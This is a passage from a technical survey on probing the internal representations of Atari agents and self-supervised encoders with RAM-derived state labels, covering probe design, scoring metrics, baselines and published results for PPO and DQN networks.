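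According to the documentation released with *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, the labels are meant for full frames of 210 by 160 pixels, and probing results will be inaccurate on smaller ones. A DQN receives frames of 84 by 84, in which one pixel covers about two columns and two and a half rows of the full frame. Positions one pixel apart on the console can therefore be hard to tell apart in the DQN's input, and a probe that has to predict the exact byte will get some of them wrong however much the network retains.

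The number of labels an object has says little about its importance. Breakout has 35 labels, and 31 of them are in the miscellaneous category, which Anand and colleagues describe as the existence of each brick. A plain average over labels would give the ball's two coordinates 6 per cent of the weight and the wall 89 per cent. Anand and colleagues average by category instead, which raises the ball's share to a quarter. The 31 labels cannot each represent a single brick, because the wall has 108. The game stores each brick as one bit in a byte shared with other bricks, so one label can change when any of several bricks disappears.

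Most of these faults make a network appear to represent less of the state than it does. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that the network discarded a variable, unless another network can predict the same label from the same frames.

### OCAtari and its successors

OCAtari replaces single bytes with a list of objects, each with a type, a position, a size and a colour. It has two independent methods for obtaining the list. One finds objects in the picture by their colours and the regions where they can appear. The other reads them from memory and decodes the offsets, grids and bit patterns.

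Delfosse and colleagues used the first method to build the second. They let people, random agents and DQNs play while the program tracked objects on the screen, then looked for bytes whose values correlated with an object's position. They also changed bytes one at a time and checked how the picture changed. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the byte controls what appears on the screen.

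The two methods can also be used to check the labels against each other; AtariARI had no such check. Delfosse and colleagues compared the methods on 500 frames per agent and game, counting an object as a match if its two positions were within five pixels of each other. In frames from DQN play, the F1 score, which here measures agreement between the methods, averaged 0.90 across games. The score was nearly 1 in Breakout and 0.97 in Pong, but 0.67 in Demon Attack.

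The methods agreed least on small, fast objects. In Space Invaders, the F1 score was 0.99 for the aliens but only 0.43 for the bullets. Only 32 per cent of the bullets in memory had a match in the picture, as one would expect if the game draws them on alternate frames. Because of the five-pixel tolerance, a high score does not prove that a label is correct to the pixel.

According to Delfosse and colleagues, AtariARI gives all the information needed to play in 16 of its 22 games. It has no labels for the shields in Space Invaders, the enemies in H.E.R.O. or some of the enemies in Demon Attack and Q\*bert. It also has none for the tankers, helicopters and bridges in River Raid, so even a perfect probe score there wouldn't show whether an agent represents most of what the player has to shoot or avoid. Delfosse and colleagues also list Seaquest's oxygen bar as missing, but Anand and colleagues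 name the oxygen meter as one of their labels, so that entry looks like a mistake.

The 2023 version of OCAtari could read objects from memory in 44 games, and a later poster puts the number at more than 50. OCAtari still leaves out fixed scenery such as the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, which is not in the memory. AtariARI's code has not changed since November 2023.

JAXtari, Delfosse and colleagues' 2026 rewrite of more than 45 Atari games, stores positions, velocities and scores as named variables, which removes the need to decode bytes. One setting provides only the objects visible on the screen and omits internal quantities such as the counters that determine when an enemy reappears.

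These are new programs, however, and may still differ slightly from the originals in timing and collisions. Delfosse and colleagues compared learning curves in 15 games and found them similar, but for PPO agents, not DQNs. They also warn that such differences prevent agents from moving directly from one simulator to the other. A researcher who wants JAXtari's cleaner labels for a DQN would therefore have to train a new network on the rewritten games. For the networks that researchers examined between 2015 and 2021, the labels still have to come from the original 128 bytes.

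## Training and scoring a linear probe

A linear probe predicts a RAM label from a network's frozen activations, so if the probe is accurate on new frames, the activations must already contain information about the label.

### From activations to a predicted byte

In the procedure of *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, the researcher freezes the network's weights, runs every frame through the network and records the activations of one layer as a list of numbers $h$. A separate probe for each label then computes

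$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b), \qquad p_v = \frac{e^{(Wh+b)_v}}{\sum_{u=0}^{255} e^{(Wh+b)_u}}$$

The weights $W$ and offsets $b$ produce one number for each of the 256 possible byte values, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. A probe on the 512 units of a DQN's last hidden layer has $256 \times 512 + 256 = 131{,}328$ parameters. It is linear because it only takes weighted sums of the activations before the softmax.

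Training minimises the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true byte. A probe that gives all 256 values the same probability has a loss of $\log 256 \approx 5.55$, and one that gives the true value a probability of 1 has a loss of zero. The gradients change $W$ and $b$ but stop at $h$, so the labels cannot change the network. Anand and colleagues fit each probe on the 35,000 training frames, use the validation frames to decide when to lower the learning rate and when to stop, and compute the score on the test frames.

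The probe's prediction is the value with the highest probability. For a given value, *precision* ($P$) is the share of the probe's predictions of that value that are correct, and *recall* ($R$) is the share of the value's occurrences that the probe predicts correctly. The F1 score combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$. A common score for the whole label is the average of its values' F1 scores, weighted by how often each value occurs. A probe that always guesses the same value gets a lower weighted F1 score than accuracy. If that value occurs in half of all frames, the probe's accuracy is 50 per cent, but its weighted F1 score is only 0.33.

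### One pixel off or fifty

A 256-way classifier treats byte values as unordered categories. If the ball is at position 100, predictions of 101 and 150 count as equally wrong. Tupper and Neshatian raised this objection in *Evaluating Learned State Representations for Atari* (2020) and proposed regression for positions.

Ridge regression predicts a number, $\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$, and chooses the weights that minimise

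$$\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The penalty $\alpha$ keeps the weights small so that the probe is less likely to fit noise. The usual score is the coefficient of determination,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the mean of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that always predicts the mean scores 0, and a worse one has a negative score. The table compares two imaginary probes on five frames.

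| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Ball at 60 | 61 | 110 |
| Ball at 80 | 79 | 30 |
| Ball at 100 | 101 | 150 |
| Ball at 120 | 119 | 70 |
| Ball at 140 | 141 | 190 |
| Accuracy and F1 score | 0 | 0 |
| $R^2$ | 0.999 | −2.13 |

If probe A's estimate of the ball's position is always one pixel off and probe B's is always fifty pixels off, the classification scores do not distinguish them, even though probe A is accurate enough to show where the ball is. A network that encodes positions to within a few pixels can therefore have a low F1 score and a high $R^2$.

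Regression does not suit every label. Room numbers, for example, only identify rooms, so a classifier is a natural fit. Tupper and Neshatian judged about three quarters of AtariARI's variables to be numerical, but used regression only for positions, partly because some games split a large score over several bytes.

A classifier can also do what a regression does. If the row of $W$ for value $v$ is $cvw$ and its offset is $-cv^2/2$, then the number it produces equals

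$$-\tfrac{c}{2}\,(v - w \cdot h)^2$$

plus a term that is the same for every $v$, so the classifier picks the byte value closest to $w \cdot h$. To separate neighbouring values with confidence, however, it needs a large $c$, and a probe that stops training early may not get there.

### Present but not linearly readable

Information is *present* in a layer if some function of the activations, however complicated, recovers it. It is *linearly readable* if a weighted sum is enough. Suppose two units each take the value 1 or −1, and the ball is in the upper half of the screen exactly when their signs agree. Together, the two units determine which half the ball is in, but no linear probe can get more than three of the four combinations right. A probe with one hidden layer can get all four right because it can first compute whether the signs agree.

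The right kind of probe depends on the layer. A DQN computes its Q-values as weighted sums of the last hidden layer's activations, so a linear probe on that layer extracts information in the same way the output layer does. In an earlier layer, a linear probe may miss information that still affects the Q-values, because later layers can transform it nonlinearly.

Tupper and Neshatian used probes with one hidden layer as wide as the representation, reasoning that an agent's own policy network can use information that is encoded nonlinearly. In *Learning Task-Independent Game State Representations from Unlabeled Images*, Trivedi, Makantasis and colleagues (2022) used linear probes to measure the representation rather than the probe's capacity to decode it.

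The choice between a linear and a nonlinear probe can reverse a conclusion about what a network represents. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two networks, DIAMOND and IRIS, that predict the next frames of Atari games but are not agents. In one late layer of DIAMOND, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout had an $R^2$ of −0.27, while a probe with two hidden layers reached 0.91. In IRIS, the $R^2$ of the two kinds of probe never differed by more than 0.06 at their best layers.

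Even a nonlinear probe can miss information that is present. Tupper and Neshatian trained autoencoders, which compress a picture into a short list of numbers and then redraw it. For Boxing, the networks redrew both boxers in the right places from 100 numbers, so those numbers must have contained the positions. Yet the probes' $R^2$ for those positions never rose much above 0.6. A low score therefore shows only that this probe, trained on this much data, could not read the variable, not that the network discarded it.

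### Controls and the mistakes they catch

A high score can mislead too, and researchers use several controls to find out where it comes from.

The simplest baseline, the **majority class**, always predicts the most common value in the training frames. Comparing a probe with this baseline exposes labels that look decodable only because they rarely change. For regression, the equivalent baseline predicts the mean, and $R^2$ already includes that comparison.

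Training the same probe on a random network, meaning an untrained one with the same architecture, shows how much of the game state can be read before the network learns anything. This baseline is often high because random filters respond to where objects are. On AtariARI's labels, a random network scored 0.75 in H.E.R.O. and 0.17 in Pong.

A wider network can raise a probe's score even without training. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth variable from a sufficiently wide random network. In the paper's simulation, the network's input depended on two hidden coordinates, and a probe recovered both almost perfectly at a width of about 100 units. Probes did worse on a random vision network given drawings of people and animals, with an average $R^2$ of 0.33 for the positions, against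 0.88 for a trained network. But that baseline used a fixed ridge penalty, and choosing the penalty by cross-validation doubled it to 0.66, so the poorly tuned probe had made training look more effective than it was.

Kutluozen and colleagues also suggest reversing the regression to predict the activations from the variables. The resulting $R^2$ is the share of the layer's variation that the variables account for linearly. It was 0.18 for the trained vision network and 0.02 for the random one. This comes closer than an ordinary probe to measuring how much of a layer represents the state, although a variable that the network encodes along a curve also gets a low score.

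A linear probe trained on raw pixels shows which variables can be predicted without a network. In Zhang's Breakout data, this probe predicted the paddle's position with an $R^2$ of 0.999, so IRIS's equally high score for the paddle is not evidence of learning. For the ball's horizontal position, the $R^2$ was −1.31 with raw pixels and 0.85 with IRIS.

**Shuffled labels.** Shuffling labels between frames destroys any real relationship between frame and label, so a probe score above the floor points to an error in the procedure. A well-regularised regression on shuffled labels should predict roughly the mean and score about zero, but Zhang reports about −0.5, which suggests that the probes were overfitting. Zhang's random-network baseline is −1.14 even for the paddle, which a probe can recover almost perfectly from raw pixels. Baselines that low probably reflect the probe's settings more than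 missing information, so they exaggerate how much the trained networks added.

**Control tasks.** *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a more demanding test for probes of language models. The test assigns each distinct word a random part of speech, which stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

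A linear probe on the language model ELMo was 97.2 per cent accurate on real part-of-speech labels and 71.2 per cent accurate on random labels. A probe with one hidden layer was 97.3 per cent accurate on the real labels and 92.8 per cent accurate on the random ones. Its selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, was therefore 4.5 points, compared with 26.0 for the linear probe.

A trained layer may have learned something even if a probe on it is no more accurate than a probe on a random network. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was 96.6 per cent accurate, and one on an untrained version was 96.3 per cent accurate. But selectivity, measured with the control task, was 31.4 points for the trained version and 20.6 for the untrained one, which suggests that probes on the untrained version relied more on recognising individual words.

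Atari frames offer shortcuts similar to those that words provide, such as how far the game has progressed. To test for this one, a researcher could give each stretch of 50 steps since the start of a game its own random label. If a probe predicts these labels in new games, it can tell how far the game has progressed, and it could use the same cue to predict the score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this idea to language models, with one random label for each position in a chain of reasoning. Another control in the paper shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. The equivalent in Pong would be to shuffle the ball's heights among frames with the same paddle height. If the probe did no better on the real heights than on the shuffled ones, it would be predicting the ball's height from the paddle's.

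*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are unnatural because each word has a fixed label, so the best possible model only memorises. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces the comparison with a count of the bits needed to transmit the labels given the activations, which directly penalises the probe's complexity. Selectivity is still used, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still recommends it.

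A supervised ceiling is the score the architecture achieves when the whole network, including the probe, is trained only to predict the labels. It helps identify labels that no such network could predict, for example because the object is invisible. Trivedi and colleagues had no such ceiling when they probed for the state of a football simulator. Their best method had an average $R^2$ of 0.27, but some of the 22 players are usually off screen, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall is due to the encoder.

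### The share of headroom recovered

A raw score of 0.60 is poor if an untrained network gets 0.58, and excellent if the ceiling is 0.62. A fairer measure is the *share of headroom recovered*:

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The supervised score is the ceiling. The share measures how much can be decoded in total if the floor is the majority-class score, and how much training added if the floor is the random network's score. With the random network as the floor, the share is negative if training made the variables harder to decode.

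Anand and colleagues measured both floors and the ceiling for 22 games, so their results can calibrate the scale. The table gives their mean F1 scores on frames from a random player. Only the supervised network learned from labels, and none of the networks learned from reward.

| Network | Mean F1 score | Share above majority class | Share above random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority class (no network) | 0.14 | 0 | – |
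| Random network | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Variational autoencoder (VAE) | 0.40 | 0.38 | −0.11 |
| Next-frame pixel prediction | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Contrastive predictive coding (CPC) | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| ST-DIM | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Supervised | 0.82 | 1 | 1 |

An untrained network scores 0.44, meaning it achieves 44 per cent of the possible improvement over guessing, so a trained network with the same score shows no benefit from training. The VAE, which learns to compress and reconstruct frames, scores slightly lower than the untrained network. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, the VAE scores 0.01 and the untrained network scores 0.50. The VAE's loss counts errors over the whole frame, so leaving out a small object increases it only slightly.

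The ranking is the same if accuracy replaces the F1 score. The results also change little with the player that generates the frames. On frames from the PPO player, ST-DIM scored 0.62, the random network 0.38 and the supervised network 0.78. ST-DIM's score was therefore 0.60 of the way from the random network's to the supervised network's, instead of 0.63.

A method can score above the ceiling, because the supervised network that sets it also learns from a finite set of labelled frames. In Tennis, on frames from the PPO player, the supervised network scored 0.61 and ST-DIM scored 0.65, so ST-DIM's share is 1.11. The share is also unstable when the floor and ceiling are close together, and averaging the shares across games can give a different result from computing one share from the averaged scores.

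### Small objects and large displays

Scores differ as much between kinds of variable as between methods, again on frames from the random player.

| Category | Random network | ST-DIM | Supervised | ST-DIM's share above random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small objects | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Agent's position | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Other positions | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
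| Score, clock, lives and display | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

The game score and lives are easy because each digit or symbol appears in a fixed place and changes the same pixels every time. A ball is harder because it covers only a few pixels and can be almost anywhere. Even the supervised network reaches only 0.66 on small objects, so a network that scores 0.5 on the ball has not necessarily lost half the information it could have kept. ST-DIM's raw score is lower for small objects than for the agent's position, but its share of the headroom is higher for small objects.

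ST-DIM, short for Spatiotemporal Deep Infomax, is the method that Anand and colleagues proposed. It trains an encoder $\phi$, a network that turns each frame into a list of 256 numbers, to match frames with their successors. Given a frame $x_t$, the encoder must make the true next frame score higher than frames from other moments in the same batch. The loss for one patch of the screen is

$$-\log \frac{\exp\left(\phi(x_t)^\top W_g\, \phi_{m,n}(x_{t+1})\right)}{\sum_{x^*} \exp\left(\phi(x_t)^\top W_g\, \phi_{m,n}(x^*)\right)}$$

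where $\phi_{m,n}$ is the encoder's description of the patch at grid position $(m,n)$, taken from an intermediate layer, and $x^*$ ranges over the candidate next frames. A second loss matches each patch with the same patch one step later. Because every patch has its own loss, the encoder cannot succeed everywhere by describing one conspicuous part of the screen, and a small object matters in the patch it occupies. The score inside the exponential is linear in each of the two descriptions, which Anand and colleagues expect to favour linearly readable features. A linear probe may therefore suit ST-DIM better than its competitors.

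### The clock and the boxers

CPC, like ST-DIM, learns to match frames with later ones, but it compares descriptions of whole frames instead of using a separate loss for each patch. This can be a problem in Boxing, where the screen shows two boxers, their scores and a clock that counts down the round. The clock alone is almost enough to identify the next frame, so an encoder that represents the clock can reach a low loss without representing the boxers.

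CPC mostly captured the clock. Its F1 score was 0.79 for the clock, but only 0.19 and 0.04 for the horizontal and vertical positions of the player's boxer, and 0.15 and 0.04 for the opponent's. ST-DIM scored 0.92 for the clock and between 0.37 and 0.56 for the four positions. Without the patches, ST-DIM had the same problem as CPC, scoring 0.81 for the clock and at most 0.17 for any position.

Pixel prediction showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.27 for the clock but between 0.42 and 0.54 for the boxers, who take up far more of the picture.

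CPC's average score for Boxing was 0.29, above the random network's 0.19. It had learned a great deal about the clock and almost nothing about where the boxers were. What a network represents depends on what its loss requires, and scores for individual variables are needed to see this, because the same average could come from learning a little about everything.

### Probing for reward and expert actions

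State labels exist for only some games, and a high probe score does not guarantee that an agent built on the representation will play well. *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposed two probes that need no access to the console's memory. One predicts whether the current frame brings a reward, and the other predicts which action an expert, a fully trained DQN, would take. Both are linear classifiers on frozen features, trained with cross-entropy.

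Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues tested the probes on nine games. Each probe used 100,000 frames, four fifths of them for training. The frames for the reward probe came from the start of a DQN's training, when its play was almost random, and those for the action probe came from the end. Rewards were rare in the early frames, occurring in 1.5 per cent of them in Seaquest and 13.2 per cent in Krull. A probe that always predicted "no reward" in Seaquest would be 98.5 per cent accurate, so they report F1 scores.

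To see whether the probes predicted later performance, they froze each pretrained encoder and trained a value-based agent on top of it for 100,000 steps, about two hours of play. They scaled the agent's score so that random play is 0 and human play is 1. Agents averaged 0.24 with the encoder that had the lowest reward-probe score, 52.7 out of 100, and 0.96 with the encoder that had the highest, 70.3. Ranking the nine encoders in their results by reward-probe score gave almost the same order as ranking them by agent score, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The action probe predicted agent scores less well, with reported correlations of 0.57 and 0.39 for two ways of averaging those scores.

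On the four games that overlap with AtariARI, the reward probe's rank correlation with performance was 0.78. The state probes' correlation was 0.53, just short of statistical significance. With so few encoders and games, this difference is suggestive at best. When the nine games were analyzed individually, the reward probe's correlation was significant in only three.

The reward probe takes little compute and needs no labels beyond the game's own rewards. *On the Importance of Feature Decorrelation for Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2023) adopted both probes, and each took less than five minutes to run. Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues note that if frames with a reward look completely different from the rest, even a random network will separate them, so the reward probe cannot rank encoders.

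The reward probe has a deeper limitation as a measure of how much of the game state a network keeps. A network that kept only the information that predicts return could do very well on the probe and still have lost the clock, the score and most of the objects on the screen.

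## What probes found in agents trained on reward

An appendix to *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* describes a first attempt to probe agents trained on reward. For each of the 22 games, Anand and colleagues trained a PPO agent, froze its network and fitted linear probes to the layer that feeds both its action probabilities and its estimate of the state's value. The probes' mean F1 score was 0.27, compared with 0.38 for the same kind of probe on an untrained network and 0.11 for always guessing the most common value.

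The game state was apparently harder to read from an agent trained on reward than from an untrained one. The trained agent used PPO, a policy-gradient method, so this is not a measurement of a DQN. It is still the broadest test of how much of the game state a reward-trained Atari agent represents.

The frames came from the PPO agents' own play, for which the supervised ceiling is 0.78 and the majority-class floor is 0.11. Probes on the PPO agents scored 0.27, which is $(0.27-0.11)/(0.78-0.11)$, or about 24 per cent, of the way from floor to ceiling. The untrained network got about 40 per cent of the way. The table lists every game, starting with the one where PPO fell furthest below the untrained network.

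| Game | Agent's mean score | Majority class | Untrained | PPO | Supervised | PPO minus untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.88 | −0.61 |
| Private Eye | −10 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.99 | −0.40 |
| Venture | 0 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.69 | −0.24 |
| Boxing | 93.3 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.87 | −0.18 |
| Pitfall | 0 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.92 | −0.16 |
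| River Raid | 20,632 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.59 | −0.15 |
| Video Pinball | 356,362 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.79 | −0.15 |
| Frostbite | 3,561 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.85 | −0.14 |
| Seaquest | 1,620 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.90 | −0.14 |
| Bowling | 29.8 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.98 | −0.13 |
| H.E.R.O. | 44,999 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.96 | −0.12 |
| Breakout | 580.4 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
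| Freeway | 33.5 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.76 | −0.10 |
| Space Invaders | 2,892.5 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.65 | −0.09 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,588 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.71 | −0.08 |
| Yars' Revenge | 5,520 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.74 | −0.05 |
| Berzerk | 1,913 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.61 | −0.03 |
| Demon Attack | 428,165 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.76 | −0.03 |
| Q\*bert | 30,590 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.65 | −0.02 |
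| Pong | 21 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.87 | −0.01 |
| Asteroids | 489,862 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Tennis | −4.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.61 | +0.41 |

An untrained network is a stronger baseline than it may seem. *On the Interplay Between Sparsity and Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) froze the hidden layer of Q-networks at its random starting weights and trained only what came after it. In Breakout, even a sparse random layer was enough for good play. Random features therefore carry information that a Q-learner can use, as well as information that a probe can find.

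### Agents that never scored

In Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Private Eye and Venture, the agents finished with a mean score of zero or less. These four games make the average much lower.

| Games | Majority class | Untrained | PPO | Supervised | Untrained share of headroom | PPO share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 22 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Four where the agent never scored | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
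| Other 18 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Other 18 without Tennis | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

The four games in which PPO agents found no reward make up less than a fifth of the benchmark but more than half of PPO's total shortfall against the untrained network. The average gap is 0.11 across all 22 games and 0.06 across the other 18. Without Tennis, where PPO scores above the untrained network, the gap across the remaining 17 games is 0.09, and PPO is below the untrained network in 16 of them and level in one.

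It is tempting to read the low average as compression, with the agents keeping what predicts return and dropping the rest. For the four scoreless games that reading doesn't work. A return that is always zero allows the network to merge every frame but doesn't push it to. Nor can such a network show that training selects the useful variables, since there was nothing to select for. (Pitfall and Private Eye also take points away, so an agent that scores about zero there may have learned to stay out of trouble.)

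The PPO agent's representation seems to have collapsed on Montezuma's Revenge. Its probe score of 0.07 is no better than the majority class's 0.08, so the probe recovered essentially nothing from the layer, although an untrained network scored 0.68 on the same frames. One plausible explanation is that the layer's units stopped activating. A rectified unit whose input is negative on every frame outputs zero and receives no gradient, so it tends to stay at zero, and a layer of such units can still predict a return of zero. Anand and colleagues do not report how many units were active, so this remains a guess.

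### Tennis

In Tennis, PPO scored 0.66, far above the untrained network's 0.25. Like ST-DIM, it also beat the supervised network, whose 0.61 was meant to be a ceiling. That score is probably too low to serve as one, because pixel prediction (0.65) and CPC (0.63) beat it too. The supervised network reached 0.81 on frames from a random player, so it seems to have trained or generalised badly on the data set used here.

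Anand and colleagues don't explain PPO's own probe score in Tennis. The agent wasn't especially good at the game, losing slightly more points than it won. But the result shows that the procedure can read a PPO agent's layer when the information is there in a suitable form, which rules out a fault that affected every PPO network equally. It also shows that training on reward doesn't always make the state harder to read. Because the study used one agent per game, it can't show whether a second Tennis agent would have given the same result.

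### A perfect Pong player with a score of 0.09

The Pong agent won 21–0, the best possible result, but its probe F1 score was 0.09. In Boxing, where a knockout ends the match at 100 points, the agent averaged 93.3 and its F1 score was 0.12. These results are the hardest to reconcile with the view that the probe score measures what an agent knows about the game.

Anand and colleagues give only one PPO score per game, not one per variable, but the Pong score limits how high the ball's score could have been. The labels fall into four categories, and the game's score is the mean of the four. Even if the paddles and the points scored had contributed nothing, the ball's two coordinates could have averaged no more than about 0.38, and the real figure is almost certainly lower.

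A network can represent the ball's position linearly when its training requires it. On the same frames, ST-DIM scored 0.79 for the game as a whole. In the frame-predicting networks that Zhang examined, linear probes predicted the Pong ball's position with an $R^2$ of 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND, though $R^2$ is more forgiving than the F1 score.

The F1 score counts near misses as errors, which may partly explain how an agent can win every point without a readable ball position. An agent that places the ball within three pixels can hit it and still get an F1 score close to zero.

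The agent may also encode the ball's height relative to its paddle instead of the ball's absolute height, since the relative height is what it needs to choose between up and down. If the layer holds only the difference between the two heights, it holds 10 both when the ball is at 120 and the paddle at 110 and when they are at 80 and 70. A probe for the ball's absolute height can't separate these cases, although the agent has what it needs in both. AtariARI has no labels for relative positions.

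Alternatively, the agent may hardly need to track the ball for much of the game. A policy can win at Pong by repeating a shot that the built-in opponent always misses, and the random actions during data collection would disrupt this routine only some of the time. The published scores do not distinguish between these explanations. Regression probes would test the first explanation, and labels for the difference in height would test the second.

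An agent can therefore play well and still have a low probe score. In Boxing, the untrained network had a probe score of 0.30, and some of the information the probe could read disappeared during training while the agent became very good. This is better evidence for selective loss than anything in the four scoreless games. Separate scores for the clock and the boxers would strengthen the evidence, because losing only the clock is very different from losing the opponent's position.

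### How far to trust the low scores

The size of a layer's activations affects how quickly a probe trains by gradient descent. If every activation shrinks by a factor of $c$, the layer contains the same information, but the probe needs weights $c$ times as large to make the same predictions, and its gradients are $c$ times smaller. Plain gradient descent therefore needs about $c^2$ times as many steps, or 100 times as many for activations a tenth of the size. Optimisers that rescale their gradients, such as Adam, reduce this slowdown but don't eliminate it.

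Anand and colleagues list a single probe learning rate, 0.0003, for all the networks, and they stopped training the probes when the validation loss no longer improved. Their listed settings do not include rescaling the activations first. Reward training does not fix the scale of the hidden layer, because larger output weights can make up for smaller activations, so some PPO layers may have been at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to what they encode. Standardising every unit to the same variance before fitting the probes would be an easy way to check this.

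The probes read only the last hidden layer, where the pressure to discard information is greatest, and only at the end of training. The appendix gives the training length as 50 million frames in its text but 50 million timesteps in its table, which could differ by a factor of four because each action lasts four frames. The network also received one frame at a time. A standard DQN receives a stack of four, so it depends less on indirect cues to motion and may learn different features.

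The largest gap is between PPO and Q-learning. PPO outputs only action probabilities and one state value, so in theory its last hidden layer can drop distinctions that a DQN's has to retain. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that when on-policy agents such as PPO have separate networks for the policy (the actor) and the value estimate (the critic), the two systematically extract different information from the same environment. In the AtariARI agents, the actor and critic shared one layer, so the score of 0.27 reflects a compromise between them. Neither is a Q-network, so the score may not carry over to DQNs.

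Anand and colleagues call the results "preliminary" and ask for a thorough investigation over different policies and models, but they note that the results agree with two earlier papers arguing that model-free agents have trouble encoding high-level state.

### The missing experiment on Q-networks

No published study appears to have applied AtariARI's full set of labels to value-based agents such as DQN, Rainbow (a DQN with several later improvements) or their successors. Researchers have measured how similar a DQN's layers are to hand-annotated features of Pong, but that comparison doesn't give a separate score for each variable across the benchmark.

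Trained agents and labels for the game state have been available for years. *An Atari Model Zoo* (2018) collected agents trained with several algorithms, including the DQN descendants Rainbow and Ape-X, and used the 1,024-bit RAM state to analyse them. The labels followed in 2019, but they require larger frames than a standard DQN takes. *Pretraining the Vision Transformer using self-supervised methods* (2022) gives this requirement and the limit of 22 games as reasons for choosing another test, in which probes predict actions from an imitation task instead of RAM values.

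Researchers who adopted AtariARI mostly used it for its original purpose, comparing methods that learn without reward. *State Representation Learning Using an Unbalanced Atlas* (2023), for example, evaluates self-supervised encoders on 19 of the games, using frames from a random player. *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examined a Rainbow agent, but measured general properties of its features, such as diversity and orthogonality. It also treated the convolutional layers as the representation and everything after them as the value network, so the representation excluded the layer that matters most here.

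The closest recent work on a DQN's last hidden layer uses no labels. In *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness*, DuPlessie trained 24 DQNs on Ms. Pac-Man, then trained a sparse autoencoder on that layer of each network. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature will mean something to a person. The layer had 512 units, and the dictionary had 2,048 features, only 50 of which could be active at a time.

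Between 70 and 85 per cent of the features never activated in 2,500 games. In 17 of the 24 networks, fewer than 512 remained in use. The best-playing networks tended to have a moderate number of live features, although this relationship explained only a third of the variation in scores. The number of live features does not give the number of state variables represented, but individual features give some idea of what the layer encodes.

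One feature was active on 8 per cent of frames and discouraged moves down or to the right. It was most active when Ms. Pac-Man was leaving the bottom-right corner after eating a power-up. The feature combines a place, a recent event and a preference between actions, which AtariARI's labels would divide among several bytes or leave out. Another feature responded to two unrelated situations, a power-up ahead in the top-right corner and a ghost to catch in the same direction. DuPlessie counts this as the autoencoder's failure to separate two concepts, but one would also expect it if the layer represents situations alike when they call for similar moves.

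Two hand-picked features are too few to answer the question. These DQNs were also fairly weak, with average scores from 358 to 2,411, and received only one frame at a time as input. But the frames were full-size and came from a game with 17 AtariARI labels, so the missing probe experiment would be easy to run on these DQNs.

### Q-networks with a memory

There is direct evidence outside Atari that networks trained by Q-learning can acquire useful state information and lose the rest. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained recurrent Q-networks, which carry a hidden state from one step to the next, on small tasks where the agent sees only part of the true state. In the T-maze tasks, the agent has to remember an early cue to turn the right way at a junction.

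The ideal summary of the past in such a task is the *belief*, the probability of each possible state given everything the agent has seen and done:

$$b_t(s) = P(s_t = s \mid o_0, a_0, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

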